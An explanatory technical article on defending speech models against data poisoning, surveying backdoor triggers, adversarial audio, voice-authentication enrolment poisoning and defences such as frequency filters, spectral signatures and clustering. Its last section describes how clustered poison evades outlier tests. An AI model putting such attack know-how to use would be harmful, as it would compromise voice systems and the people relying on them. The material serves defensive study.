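# Data cleaning and input filtering as partial protection against malicious samples, with frequency limits on voice data as the main case

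## How malicious samples reach a model and where they can be removed

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples. Anyone who can tamper with those examples, or with the inputs to a finished model, can make the model misbehave. Data cleaning and input filtering are two defences against such tampering. Data cleaning, or data sanitization, removes or corrects suspicious samples in a training set before training starts. Input filtering removes part of every sample, or rejects some samples, before they reach the model.

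Data cleaning and input filtering take little work compared with redesigning a model, but they give only partial protection. Voice recordings are a good case for measuring how much protection they give, because a filter removes a range of frequencies from the recording. An engineer can specify that range with two numbers, then measure how removing it affects both ordinary speech and an attack.

### A voice assistant from recording to use

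A voice assistant that plays music and works the lock on a front door is trained on recordings with transcripts, and the developer rarely makes all of them. Common Voice, a free collection, holds 33,150 hours of speech in 133 languages (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Volunteers record themselves reading scripted sentences, and other contributors verify the results. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, which would take about 77 years to play nonstop, so checking all of it by ear is impractical.

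During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its output for each recording is close to the transcript. The developer then releases the model. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces what happens each time somebody speaks to the model. The sound crosses the room, losing strength and picking up echoes and background noise. A microphone turns it into an electrical signal, which a converter turns into numbers. Software then reduces noise, cuts out silence and computes a compact description of the sound. An acoustic model matches that description to speech sounds, a language model assembles the sounds into words, and a last component identifies the requested action and triggers it.

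Newer systems merge some of these steps. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes two current designs. In the first, a speech recogniser passes its transcript to a large language model, which reasons about the text and may act on it. In the second, a single model takes the audio directly. Because the language model in the first design receives only text, no later step can check an incorrect transcript against the audio.

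### Attacks in training and attacks in use

An attacker can interfere while a model is being trained or once it is in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks partly by this timing and partly by criteria such as the attacker's goals and knowledge. A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters at the time of use to make an unmodified model give a wrong or attacker-chosen output.

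*SpeechGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for speech recognisers, says malicious samples can reach a model through third-party datasets, outsourced training and pre-trained models built by others. A developer who downloads a dataset can inspect it and remove parts of it, but one who downloads a finished model usually has no training set to clean.

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance tests usually catch this. A backdoor is harder to notice. It is a learned rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output when a certain feature, called the trigger, is present and behave normally otherwise. Suppose some of the assistant's training recordings contain the words "lock the front door" with a short, high tone behind them, and the attacker has changed their transcripts to "unlock the front door". The model may learn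 that the tone turns one command into the other. The developer's test recordings don't contain the tone, so the assistant passes its tests. Later, somebody says "lock the front door" while a nearby phone plays the tone, and the assistant unlocks the door.

Krčo and colleagues survey earlier work that used triggers other than tones, including ultrasound, birdsong, footsteps, a raised pitch and the acoustics of a particular room. In nearly all of this work, the attacker has to plant the backdoor and later supply the trigger. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues described backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use. Krčo and colleagues have since removed the need to control those inputs by making one person's natural voice the trigger. Their attacker tampers with the model during fine-tuning (further training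 of an existing model) and doesn't have to do anything else, because the backdoor activates when the victim speaks.

Adversarial examples require no access to the training process. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) describes a recording that people hear as "Play the Beatles" and a recogniser transcribes as "Unlock the front door". The attacker starts from a recording x and looks for a small change δ such that the recogniser transcribes x + δ as the attacker's chosen text. The most advanced attacks hide δ in parts of the sound that people cannot hear. Cleaning the training set does not stop these attacks, because the malicious sample is not in it.

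### Dropping, trimming and rejecting

The defender of the voice assistant can intervene in three ways.

Dropping a sample removes the whole recording and its transcript from the training set. This approach assumes, as Vassilev and colleagues put it, that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones, so outlier tests and similar methods can find them. It also removes clean recordings that look unusual, such as those of a speaker with a rare accent.

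A developer can remove part of every sample without identifying which samples are malicious. If the assistant does not need sound above 8,000 cycles per second, the developer can filter it out of all recordings, which also removes any tone an attacker has added in that range. Harmless samples lose the same frequencies. The same filter should apply in training and in use, because a recogniser works poorly on a different kind of audio from what it was trained on. The filter does not correct false transcripts. Removing the tone from the poisoned door recordings leaves "lock the front door" with the transcript "unlock the front door". These are now ordinary labelling errors, and a handful of them among thousands of correct examples should do little harm.

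An assistant can reject inputs while in use, declining to act on a recording that looks wrong and perhaps asking the user to repeat it. It will sometimes reject harmless recordings, but this defense doesn't depend on how the model was compromised. *SpeechGuard* operates while the model is running, so it covers all three routes of poisoning. The defender needs only a few clean samples and no access to the model's internals or training.

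### Sound as frequencies and as numbers

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. The simplest kind is a sine wave, A sin(2πft), where A is the amplitude (how far the pressure swings), t is time in seconds and f is the frequency in hertz (Hz), or how many times the wave repeats each second. Any more complicated wave is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this by adding a 10 Hz wave to a 100 Hz wave. The result is a fast ripple on a slow swell, and its spectrum, which plots amplitude against frequency, has one spike at 10 Hz and another at 100 Hz.

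A frequency limit is a filter that keeps only a chosen range of frequencies. A low-pass filter removes frequencies above the range, and a band-pass filter removes those above and below it. A filter's cut-off frequency is the frequency at which it begins to suppress the signal. A low-pass filter with a cut-off at 50 Hz would keep the swell in that example and remove the ripple.

A digital recording is a list of pressure measurements taken at regular intervals, and the sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. Recording a wave takes at least two measurements per cycle, one for the positive half and one for the negative half, so the highest frequency a recording can represent is half its sampling rate. This limit is called the Nyquist frequency. Telephone speech, at 8,000 samples per second, can represent frequencies up to 4,000 Hz. Speech recognisers commonly use 16,000 samples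 per second, which gives a limit of 8,000 Hz, and CD audio uses 44,100, which gives a limit of 22,050 Hz. A tone above the limit can be recorded as a false, lower frequency if it reaches the converter unfiltered. For example, at 16,000 samples per second, a 9,000 Hz tone is recorded as 7,000 Hz.

Humans hear frequencies from roughly 20 to 20,000 Hz, according to the tutorial *Audio Features from Scratch*. Speech occupies a narrower range, but estimates differ. Jurafsky and Martin place most of the information in speech below 10,000 Hz, while Eisenhofer and colleagues put the human voice at about 300 to 5,000 Hz. Telephone networks carry an even narrower range, and people still understand each other on the phone. Speech has no sharp upper limit. Vowels depend mostly on low frequencies, while hissing consonants such as "s" reach much higher and matter somewhat less for telling words apart,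 so choosing a cut-off means judging how much of the high-frequency sound in these consonants to lose.

Recognisers mostly work from a processed version of the list of measurements. The usual steps are these:

1. Software cuts the recording into frames 25 milliseconds long, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and fades each frame at its edges. At 16,000 samples per second a frame holds 400 measurements.
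2. A discrete Fourier transform computes how much of each frequency a frame contains. For a frame x of N measurements, X[k] = Σ x[n]·e^(−2πikn/N), summing over n from 0 to N − 1, and the size of X[k] gives the strength of the k-th frequency. With 400 measurements the frequencies lie 40 Hz apart.
3. A bank of filters groups these values into bands on the mel scale, which follows human pitch perception: m = 1127 ln(1 + f/700). The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones.
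4. The software takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, which leaves, say, 80 or 128 numbers per frame.

The short-time Fourier transform applies the Fourier transform to one frame after another. A spectrogram plots the result, with time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis up to half the sampling rate, and darker shading where the signal is stronger. A steady tone appears as a horizontal line.

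The mel formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the recogniser's input an attacker could use above the voice range. A frequency of 8,000 Hz corresponds to 2,840 mels, and 5,000 Hz to about 2,363. So if the bands span the whole range evenly on the mel scale, about a sixth of them, or 13 in a set of 80, lie above the range that Eisenhofer and colleagues assign to the voice. The recogniser still receives the values from those bands and can learn to use them during training.

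### Measuring an attack and its cost

Four measures recur in the research on these defences.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that produce the attacker's chosen result | The tone opens the door in 45 of 50 attempts: 90% |
| Benign accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary inputs that nobody has tampered with | The assistant gets 970 of 1,000 ordinary commands right: 97% |
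| Word error rate | Words substituted, inserted and deleted, divided by the number of words in the correct text | 6 substitutions, 3 insertions and 1 deletion against 13 correct words: 76.9% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Level of the original sound relative to the attacker's added sound, in decibels | The speech has ten times the amplitude of the added sound: 20 dB |

An attack can achieve a high success rate with little poisoned data. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) cites an attack that poisoned 1% of the training data by converting utterances into another speaker's voice and reached a 99.94% success rate.

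The word error rate in the table is Jurafsky and Martin's example, from a telephone conversation. The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript may contain any number of extra words. It also counts every word equally, so inserting "not" into a 13-word instruction gives an error rate of only 7.7%, even though it reverses the meaning.

A low error rate on clean speech is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. When Krčo and colleagues planted their backdoor in a mid-sized version of Whisper, its word error rate on a standard set of audiobook recordings rose from 3.46% to 4.15%, an increase few developers would investigate. But its error rate on a multilingual benchmark nearly doubled, from 6.69% to 13.24%, so testing on unfamiliar material can at least give developers a reason to look further.

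A lower signal-to-noise ratio means a louder attack relative to the speech. In decibels, the ratio is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the speech's amplitude divided by the added sound's amplitude, so doubling the speech relative to the added sound gains about 6 dB, and equal amplitudes give 0 dB. Chen and colleagues caution that the ratio measures the change to the signal and indicates little about what people perceive. For example, an ultrasonic tone with the same amplitude as the speech gives a poor ratio of 0 dB, but people can't hear it.

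### Protection against whom

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get through it. This attacker is the main concern because filters are hard to keep secret. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that attackers can build a working approximation of a system they cannot inspect and develop the attack on that copy. Defences that researchers tested only against attackers who didn't know about them have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team got past 13 published defences against adversarial examples by tailoring its attacks to each.

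A more basic reason to specify the attacker comes from a theoretical result on poisoned data, which Vassilev and colleagues also describe. Without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs in the data naturally. Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, whether or not its designers write it down. A frequency limit relies on the assumption that the malicious part of the sound lies outside the range the filter keeps.

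A band-pass filter from 300 to 5,000 Hz in front of a voice assistant stops an attacker who planted a 7,000 Hz tone without considering filters. It may also make the attack harder for someone who has read the specification. Eisenhofer and colleagues combined a band-pass filter with a second one that discards sounds people cannot hear, retrained the recogniser, and gave the attacker complete knowledge of the resulting system. The attacker could still produce adversarial examples, but only with added noise that averaged 24.33 dB on the paper's scale. A listening test with 355 participants confirmed that people could easily tell the tampered recordings from normal ones, which helps if someone is in the room to hear them. The filter does nothing against a recording of a voice saying "unlock the front door", as Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge, because the attack consists of ordinary speech.

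Real cases do not always fit one of these outcomes. A filter that limits audio to the telephone band, 300 to 3,400 Hz, is designed to preserve voices, but Krčo and colleagues found that it still weakened a backdoor triggered by a person's own voice. The average attack success rate fell from 90.2% to 53.2%, apparently because some of what identifies a speaker lies outside that band. The average covers three training runs with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. For three percentages to be that far apart, the filter must have nearly disabled the backdoor in one run and left it almost intact in another.

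## Cleaning a training set

To clean a training set, the developer records where each sample came from, removes duplicates and malformed files, compares each label with an independent transcription, and then tests the remaining samples for outliers. The outlier tests come last because most of them use the training set itself to estimate what normal data looks like, so any distortion in the set also affects their results.

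### Origins, duplicates and labels

For every recording, the developer should store the source dataset, the contributor's account, the date and a checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file). These records don't block malicious samples by themselves, but if a later check finds a false transcript, the developer can use them to find everything else from the same account.

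The record also helps to set an upper limit on the share of poisoned recordings, which several outlier tests need as a setting. If the developer trusts the sources of 98% of the recordings, at most 2% are poisoned. This limit applies only to the whole set, so the share can be much higher within a single label. In a set of 100,000 recordings, 2% is 2,000. If an attacker gave all 2,000 the label of a command with only 1,500 clean recordings, the poisoned recordings would outnumber the clean ones.

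Exact duplicates share a checksum, so software finds them at once. Near-copies take longer to find because the developer has to compare spectrograms or similar summaries. The most suspicious pairs are near-copies with different labels. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) created such pairs for their image experiments. They copied clean training images, added a trigger to the copies, changed the copies' labels and added them to the set alongside the correctly labelled originals. An attacker who alters the originals in place, or records new material, leaves no such pairs.

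Most malformed files are accidents, such as silent recordings, wrong sampling rates or a full transcript paired with a recording of half the sentence. They still need to be removed before the outlier tests are run. Some of these tests remove a fixed number of the most unusual samples, so each malformed file they remove means one fewer poisoned sample they can catch.

To check the labels, the developer runs a recogniser over every recording and compares its output with the supplied transcript. The recogniser is trained on other data, because one trained on the same data might have learned the same false labels. If the recording contains "lock the front door" and the transcript has "unlock the front door", one word in four differs, a word error rate of 25%. A recogniser can easily have an error rate that high on an unfamiliar accent, so deleting everything above some error rate would remove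 the speakers whose recordings are most needed for training. It is better to flag differences in the words that determine the action, have a person listen, and correct the transcript where it is wrong.

This check finds only false labels, so it misses poisoned samples whose labels are correct. In *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems*, Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) poisoned 10% of the training data for a system that interprets spoken requests, left all the labels unchanged, and reached an attack success rate of 99.8%.

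### Distance from the class centre

An outlier test takes each sample as a list of numbers, called its feature vector. The numbers can be the band energies from a spectrogram or the values that a trained model computes in one of its inner layers. The simplest tests measure how far a sample's vector is from the average vector of its class.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) defines two such rules for a task with two classes. Here x is a sample's feature vector, y is its label, μ_y is the centre (average feature vector) of the samples with that label, and μ_−y is the centre of the other class.

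- The sphere rule keeps a sample if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y.
- The slab rule keeps a sample if |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y.

The sphere rule uses the straight-line distance to the centre, while the slab rule counts only distance along the line joining the two centres. The developer applies either rule by computing the centres, scoring every sample, and setting the thresholds r_y and s_y to remove a chosen share of the data, such as the most distant 30%.

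Suppose each recording has two features, with the centre of "lock" at (0, 0) and the centre of "unlock" at (4, 0). Two recordings labelled "lock" are at (3, 0) and (0, 3). Both are 3 units from the "lock" centre, so the sphere rule scores them the same. Their slab scores are 12 and 0. The first recording is most of the way towards "unlock" and may well have the wrong label. The second is odd in a way unrelated to the difference between the commands, perhaps because a fan was running.

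Both rules rely on poisoned samples being far from the centre of the class they are labelled as. An attacker who knows the thresholds can place samples just inside them.

### What the 2017 certificate bounds

A rule that stops known attacks may fail against a new one, so Steinhardt and colleagues looked for an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. They start with n clean samples. The attacker sees all of them, knows the defence, and adds εn poisoned samples, so ε = 0.03 means adding poisoned samples equal to 3% of the clean ones. The defender discards every sample outside a permitted region F, such as the overlap of the sphere and the slab, and trains on the rest.

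The certificate bounds the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, on ordinary test inputs. For any model θ, define

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any single point in F).

The attacker raises the training loss of a model θ the most by putting all εn samples at the single most harmful permitted point, so U(θ) is an upper bound on that loss. The defender picks the model with the lowest training loss, so the loss of the chosen model can't exceed U(θ) for any θ. The certificate is the lowest value of U that the algorithm finds.

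The algorithm finds the bound by alternating between locating the most harmful point for the current model and adjusting the model to account for that point. The points it collects form an actual attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is tight.

The argument holds only if the dataset is large enough for the training loss to resemble the test loss, and if discarding the unusual clean samples doesn't change the model much. The loss must also be convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley for training to descend into. This is true of the support vector machines in the paper's experiments (classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary), but not of neural networks, which include practically every current speech recogniser. Computing the bound also requires clean data, so it is useful for comparing defences at the design stage but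 can't show that a dataset that may already contain poison is safe.

Under these conditions, results varied greatly between datasets. In image tasks that involved telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, no attack the researchers tried pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data, and the certified ceilings were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% under the same defence. The reviews had 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most were irrelevant to a review's verdict, which left the attacker a lot of room inside the permitted region.

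Those figures assume fixed rules, which use the true class centres. A real defender usually has to estimate the centres from the contaminated data, so the attacker can shift the estimates. The defence still worked with 5% poisoned data or less, but with 30%, the error on the handwritten digits rose from 1% to 40%. The poisoned samples pulled the estimated centre towards them and rotated the slab, so points far outside the original region passed.

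A developer of voice systems can get most of the benefit of a fixed rule by recording a small trusted set in-house and computing the centres from that. A more basic limitation of the certificate for voice data is that it only bounds error on ordinary inputs, so a model can satisfy it and still have a backdoor.

### Neighbours and training loss

In a nearest-neighbour test, the developer finds the k samples (for example, 11) whose feature vectors are closest to each sample's, and removes the sample if most of them have a different label. A recording of "lock the front door" labelled "unlock the front door" will probably be closest to other "lock" recordings. The test assumes that a poisoned sample's features are closer to those of another class than to those of the class on its label.

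That assumption also applies to some poison with correct labels. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* describes feature collision, in which the attacker alters a harmless-looking sample until its feature vector nearly matches that of a chosen target from another class. In experiments where the victim reused an existing model, one altered sample was enough for a 100% success rate. The altered sample has neighbours from the target's class, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a nearest-neighbour defence against attacks of this type. This defence fails if the attacker puts many poisoned samples close together, because they become each other's neighbours and their labels agree.

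Another test uses the training loss. For a classifier, the loss on one sample is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the supplied label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The developer trains the model for a while, ranks the samples by loss and drops those with the highest, on the assumption that poisoned samples are hard to learn.

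Poisoned recordings often don't have a high loss. A tone that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than anything in the speech, so the loss on poisoned recordings may fall faster than the loss on a clean recording of someone with a cold. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) tested filtering by loss against a subtler image attack, which keeps the labels and changes each picture only slightly. Dropping the images with the highest loss removed many clean ones and failed to eliminate the poisoned ones that mattered to the attack.

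Of 500 poisoned images, about 8% were responsible for the attack's success when the model trained from scratch, and the rest could have stayed in the training set. When the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing model, the figure was around 90%. Yang and colleagues compared samples by gradient, the direction in which each one pushes the model's parameters, and found that the effective poisoned images become isolated early in training. Their defence groups each class around its most central samples and drops any central sample that attracts no others. It stopped the attacks with a slight loss of ordinary accuracy, but the experiments were on images, and the same pattern may not hold for sound.

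### Tests on features the model has learned

A trigger that is too faint to stand out in the raw data can still be prominent inside a model that has learned to use it. Two well-known tests therefore start by training a throwaway model on the suspect data.

The spectral signature test comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It runs as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole set, poison included.
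2. For one label at a time, take the feature vector R(x_i) of every sample from a late layer, and subtract the average R̂ of that label.
3. Stack the results into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the directions along which the rows vary most. Call the top direction v.
4. Give each sample the outlier score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples the developer thinks possible.
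6. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.

The test relies on the trigger pushing all the poisoned samples in the same direction, and on that push being large compared with the natural variation within the class. Tran and colleagues give a sufficient condition. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned, with ε below one half, and neither the clean nor the poisoned samples have a variance above σ² in any direction. The test then separates them if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. To meet this condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart for ε = 5% and about 24σ apart for ε = 1%. A smaller share of poison is harder to find because it contributes less to the overall variation.

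They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Adding 250 poisoned images was enough to make a model misclassify more than 90% of test images that contained the trigger, which in some cases was a single changed pixel. Adding planes mislabelled as birds raised the bird class's largest singular value, which measures the variation along v, from 1,194 to 1,613. After cleaning and retraining, the misclassification rate was within 1% of the rate for a model trained on clean data. The same calculation on the raw pixels found nothing useful.

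With a limit of 250, step 5 removes 375 images from each class, so a class with no poison loses 7.5% of its clean images. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) instead flags samples whose scores lie well above the class average, which should spare the clean classes. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the test to models that process source code, where attacks reached a 100% success rate with 1% of the data poisoned.

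Activation clustering, from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, uses a similar idea. The model gives a clean "unlock" recording and a poisoned one the same output, but it responds to the word in the first and to "lock" plus a tone in the second, so the values in its last hidden layer should differ. The developer trains on the suspect data, collects those values for every sample and separates them by label. The developer then compresses them to a few dimensions and splits each label into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the group with the nearest average. In the experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned samples ended up in a different group from the clean ones.

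K-means always produces two groups, though, even from clean data. The developer has three ways to decide whether one of them is poison:

- Compare sizes. Clean classes tended to split about evenly, so a group smaller than the largest plausible share of poison is suspect.
- Measure how distinct the groups are with a silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the other. Scores above roughly 0.10 to 0.15 suggested poison.
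- Retrain without the group and classify its members with the new model. Clean samples mostly get their own labels back. Poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class the attacker took them from.

Retraining takes the most computation of these methods but is the most informative, since it also reveals the correct label. A person can then inspect a few members of each group, which for voice data means listening to perhaps ten recordings. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* warns that subtle triggers may leave clean and poisoned samples too mixed to separate, citing a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as an example. Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel triggers from the same dataset, so running more than one test can be worthwhile.

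### A trial on spoken commands

Most of this evidence comes from images and text. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tried both tests on speech, along with one they developed, in the workshop paper *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*.

The dataset contained 85,511 one-second recordings in 12 classes: ten command words, a class for silence and background noise, and a large class of 25 other words. In the main attack, the researchers took 10% of the "other words" class, added a clap at 10% of its original volume to the start of each recording, and changed the label to "left". A model trained on the altered data classified 99.75% of "other words" recordings as "left" when they contained the clap.

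Their defence removes recordings whose labels don't seem to fit the sound. It first trains DINO, a pair of networks, on the poisoned training set without labels. The two networks receive differently distorted versions of the same recording, and one learns to match the other's output, so recordings that sound alike end up with similar feature vectors. K-means then groups all the recordings into 1,000 clusters, and the defence discards every recording whose label differs from the most common one in its cluster. An optional second round applies linear discriminant analysis, which uses the remaining labels to stretch the feature directions that separate classes, and then clusters again.

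The comparison included a perfect filter and a random filter as reference points. The perfect filter removes all the poisoned samples and nothing else, which is possible only for someone who already knows which samples are poisoned. The random filter removes 30% of the data at random.

| Defence | Poisoned samples removed | Clean samples removed | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
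| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% | 86.91% |
| Perfect filter | 100% | 0% | 0.25% | 94.89% |
| Random filter | 29.78% | 30.04% | 99.51% | 86.03% |
| Activation clustering | 4.23% | 24.39% | 99.26% | 85.28% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.27% | 43.29% | 99.51% | 70.84% |
| DINO clusters | 99.57% | 7.42% | 1.72% | 93.64% |
| DINO clusters, second round | 99.72% | 5.50% | 0.25% | 91.37% |
| Second round, one class only | 99.72% | 0.26% | 5.15% | 94.93% |

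The accuracy column includes all test recordings, and about a twelfth of them contain the clap, so a fully successful attack by itself lowers accuracy by about 8 points. After allowing for this, spectral signatures still reduced accuracy on recordings without the clap from about 95% to about 77%, and did not remove the backdoor.

Spectral signatures removed about 70% of the 5,407 poisoned recordings, but this achieved nothing because about 1,600 remained. Thebaud and colleagues found that a few dozen are enough to make the attack success rate rise sharply, so even removing 90% would be close to useless. The DINO defence left about 15 after its second round.

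The paper suggests that the two older tests did so badly because they suit triggers that replace a few pixels better than sounds laid over speech, and because so much poison had pushed them to their limits. The class sizes support the second explanation. "Left" had 3,577 clean recordings and the attacker added 5,407 false ones, so about 60% of the class was poisoned. The mathematical condition behind spectral signatures requires that less than half be poisoned, and a developer who follows the size rule of activation clustering would throw out the smaller, clean group. DINO clusters avoid this problem because they are formed without using the labels, so a poisoned recording lands among recordings of the same spoken word, nine-tenths of which still have the correct label.

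The researchers then varied the trigger, always using the two-round version of the defence.

| Trigger | Success rate, no defence | Success rate, DINO clusters | Poisoned samples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clap, 2% volume | 100% | 0.49% | 99.82% |
| Clap, 10% volume | 99.75% | 0.25% | 99.72% |
| Clap, 10% volume, random moment | 97.30% | 0.25% | 99.85% |
| Whistle, 10% volume | 99.02% | 1.23% | 99.82% |
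| Music throughout, 10% volume | 98.28% | 20.83% | 98.61% |
| Dog bark, 10% volume | 99.75% | 22.06% | 97.56% |
| Clap, 50% volume | 100% | 99.51% | 0.02% |

The defence detected almost none of the poisoned recordings when the trigger was the loud clap. The clap probably dominated these recordings, so DINO grouped them by clap instead of by word, and they formed their own clusters with "left" as the majority label. A loud trigger is easier to catch with the other checks, however. Anyone who plays a few of the "left" recordings will hear it, and transcribing them with an independent recogniser will show that most aren't "left", provided it can still make out the words. The study tested neither check, but both take little effort compared with training DINO.

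On a training set with no poison, the defence removed 5.45% of the recordings and lowered accuracy from 94.56% to 93.76%, a loss most developers could accept. Removing samples only from the class with the most suspicious samples almost eliminates this loss, but it requires guessing which class the attacker chose. When the poison came from the much smaller "no" class, that guess was wrong, every poisoned recording stayed in the training set, and the attack succeeded 97.53% of the time.

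*Detecting Poisoning Attacks against Speech Datasets using Variational Autoencoders* (2023) describes a method that also learns features without labels, using a network that compresses and reconstructs each recording, but then clusters the features within each class. This method too outperformed two standard defences on audio data.

### Substituted recordings in voice authentication

A bank that identifies customers by voice faces a different kind of poisoning. The customer enrols by supplying a few recordings, and the attacker replaces some of them with recordings of the attacker's own voice. None of the recordings contains a trigger or any artificial sound, and the only fault in the replacements is that they are labelled with the customer's name.

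Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, tested data poisoning on systems that convert each recording into 512 numbers describing the speaker and store the average for the account. If half the recordings are the attacker's, the average lies between the two voices and can be close enough to match both. The attacker and the customer can then both log in by speaking normally, so the customer notices nothing. When five of the ten recordings for each account were replaced, attackers got into 88% to 99.7% of accounts, depending on the model and the data.

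*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* presents targeted poisoning as a doubtful threat in general, because it requires access to training and knowledge of the model that attackers rarely have. That objection is weaker here because the 88% to 99.7% range comes from models with clean training data, and the attacker didn't need to know their parameters. The attacker did need to intercept the customer's upload, which is a real obstacle, but it depends on the security of the connection, not on the model.

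Outlier tests do poorly on these accounts. When the training data are poisoned too, the model learns to give similar numbers to recordings from the same account, so it learns whatever features the customer's and the attacker's recordings share. With 5% of accounts attacked, a support vector machine caught 75% of them and wrongly flagged 47% of the normal accounts. A nearest-neighbour classifier did little better than chance, catching 58% and wrongly flagging 48%.

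As a replacement, Li and colleagues propose Guardian, a neural network trained on examples of attacked and normal accounts. It takes 512 numbers from each of two recordings in the same account, interleaves them in a 32-by-32 grid to compare them position by position, and estimates the probability that the account has been attacked. It repeats this for ten pairs and combines the estimates. Guardian caught 95.2% of attacked accounts and wrongly flagged 5.7% of normal ones.

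In a group of 1,000 new customers with 50 attacked accounts, that means about 48 correct alarms and 54 false ones, so more than half the alarms are false even with a good detector. Overall accuracy is a bad guide here because a detector that never flagged anybody would score 95%, slightly higher than Guardian's 94.4%.

Guardian is much weaker against attackers who sound very similar to the customer. Some attackers sounded similar enough to pass a simple check that compares the recordings in an account, and Guardian caught 27% or 60% of them, depending on how similarity was measured. It caught only 13.6% of accounts containing cloned copies of the customer's own voice. A separate detector of synthetic speech caught 93.9% of the accounts with cloned voices but only 5% of those with substituted human voices, so a service would need both Guardian and the detector.

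Later tests of the same design were less favourable. Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (*Securing Voice Authentication Applications Against Targeted Data Poisoning*, 2024) rebuilt Guardian's network and trained it with only 5% of accounts attacked. It detected 55% of attacks. Their modified version, which gives the rare attacked accounts more weight in training, detected 92%. But when they combined the individual predictions into one verdict per customer, no version in that comparison detected more than 70%. Detection also fell from 99% when 0.1% of users were attackers to 68% when 10% were.

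*Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, published by the same group in May 2025, describes a broader system that looks for both substituted recordings and pitch-based triggers. It detected 95% of the accounts with substituted recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and 94% in VoxCeleb, a noisier collection. Of the accounts it flagged for substitution, 24% in LibriSpeech and 32% in VoxCeleb were false alarms. The Guardian study and the one by Mohammadi and colleagues both attack about 5% of accounts and replace half the recordings in each. This makes it misleading for Mohammadi and colleagues to present their attack as more realistic than the one Guardian faced, with 5% of the data poisoned instead of 50%.

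False alarms are easier to tolerate at enrolment than in a large training set because the customer is still available. The bank can ask for new recordings over a different connection or in a branch, where an attacker who controls the customer's home network can't replace them.

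## Poisoned samples built to survive cleaning

Outlier tests catch poisoned samples that look unusual. An attacker who knows how a test scores unusualness can design poisoned samples to keep that score low. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, point out that this applies to any anomaly score a developer might choose. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, measured how much damage such an attacker can do.

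### Three attacks against five tests

The attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and adds poisoned samples equal in number to 3% of the clean ones. The attacker wants to raise the error on ordinary inputs, not plant a backdoor. The developer discards the most unusual 5% of each class and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

Koh and colleagues tried five tests: distance from the class centre, the slab rule, training loss, distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, and a singular value test that flags samples outside the main directions of variation. They ran each test separately and scored an attack by the least damage it did under any of them, so an attack had to get past all five to score well.

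The attacks get past three of the tests by placing the poisoned samples in tight clusters. Clustered samples are each other's nearest neighbours, so the neighbour test doesn't flag them. The other two tests rely on estimates that the poison itself shifts. The loss test scores samples with a model trained on the suspect data. Training may leave one stray sample poorly fitted, but fitting a hundred similar ones reduces the total loss much more, so the model fits them and they get low loss scores. In the singular value test, a large enough cluster becomes one of the main directions of variation, so its samples don't stand out.

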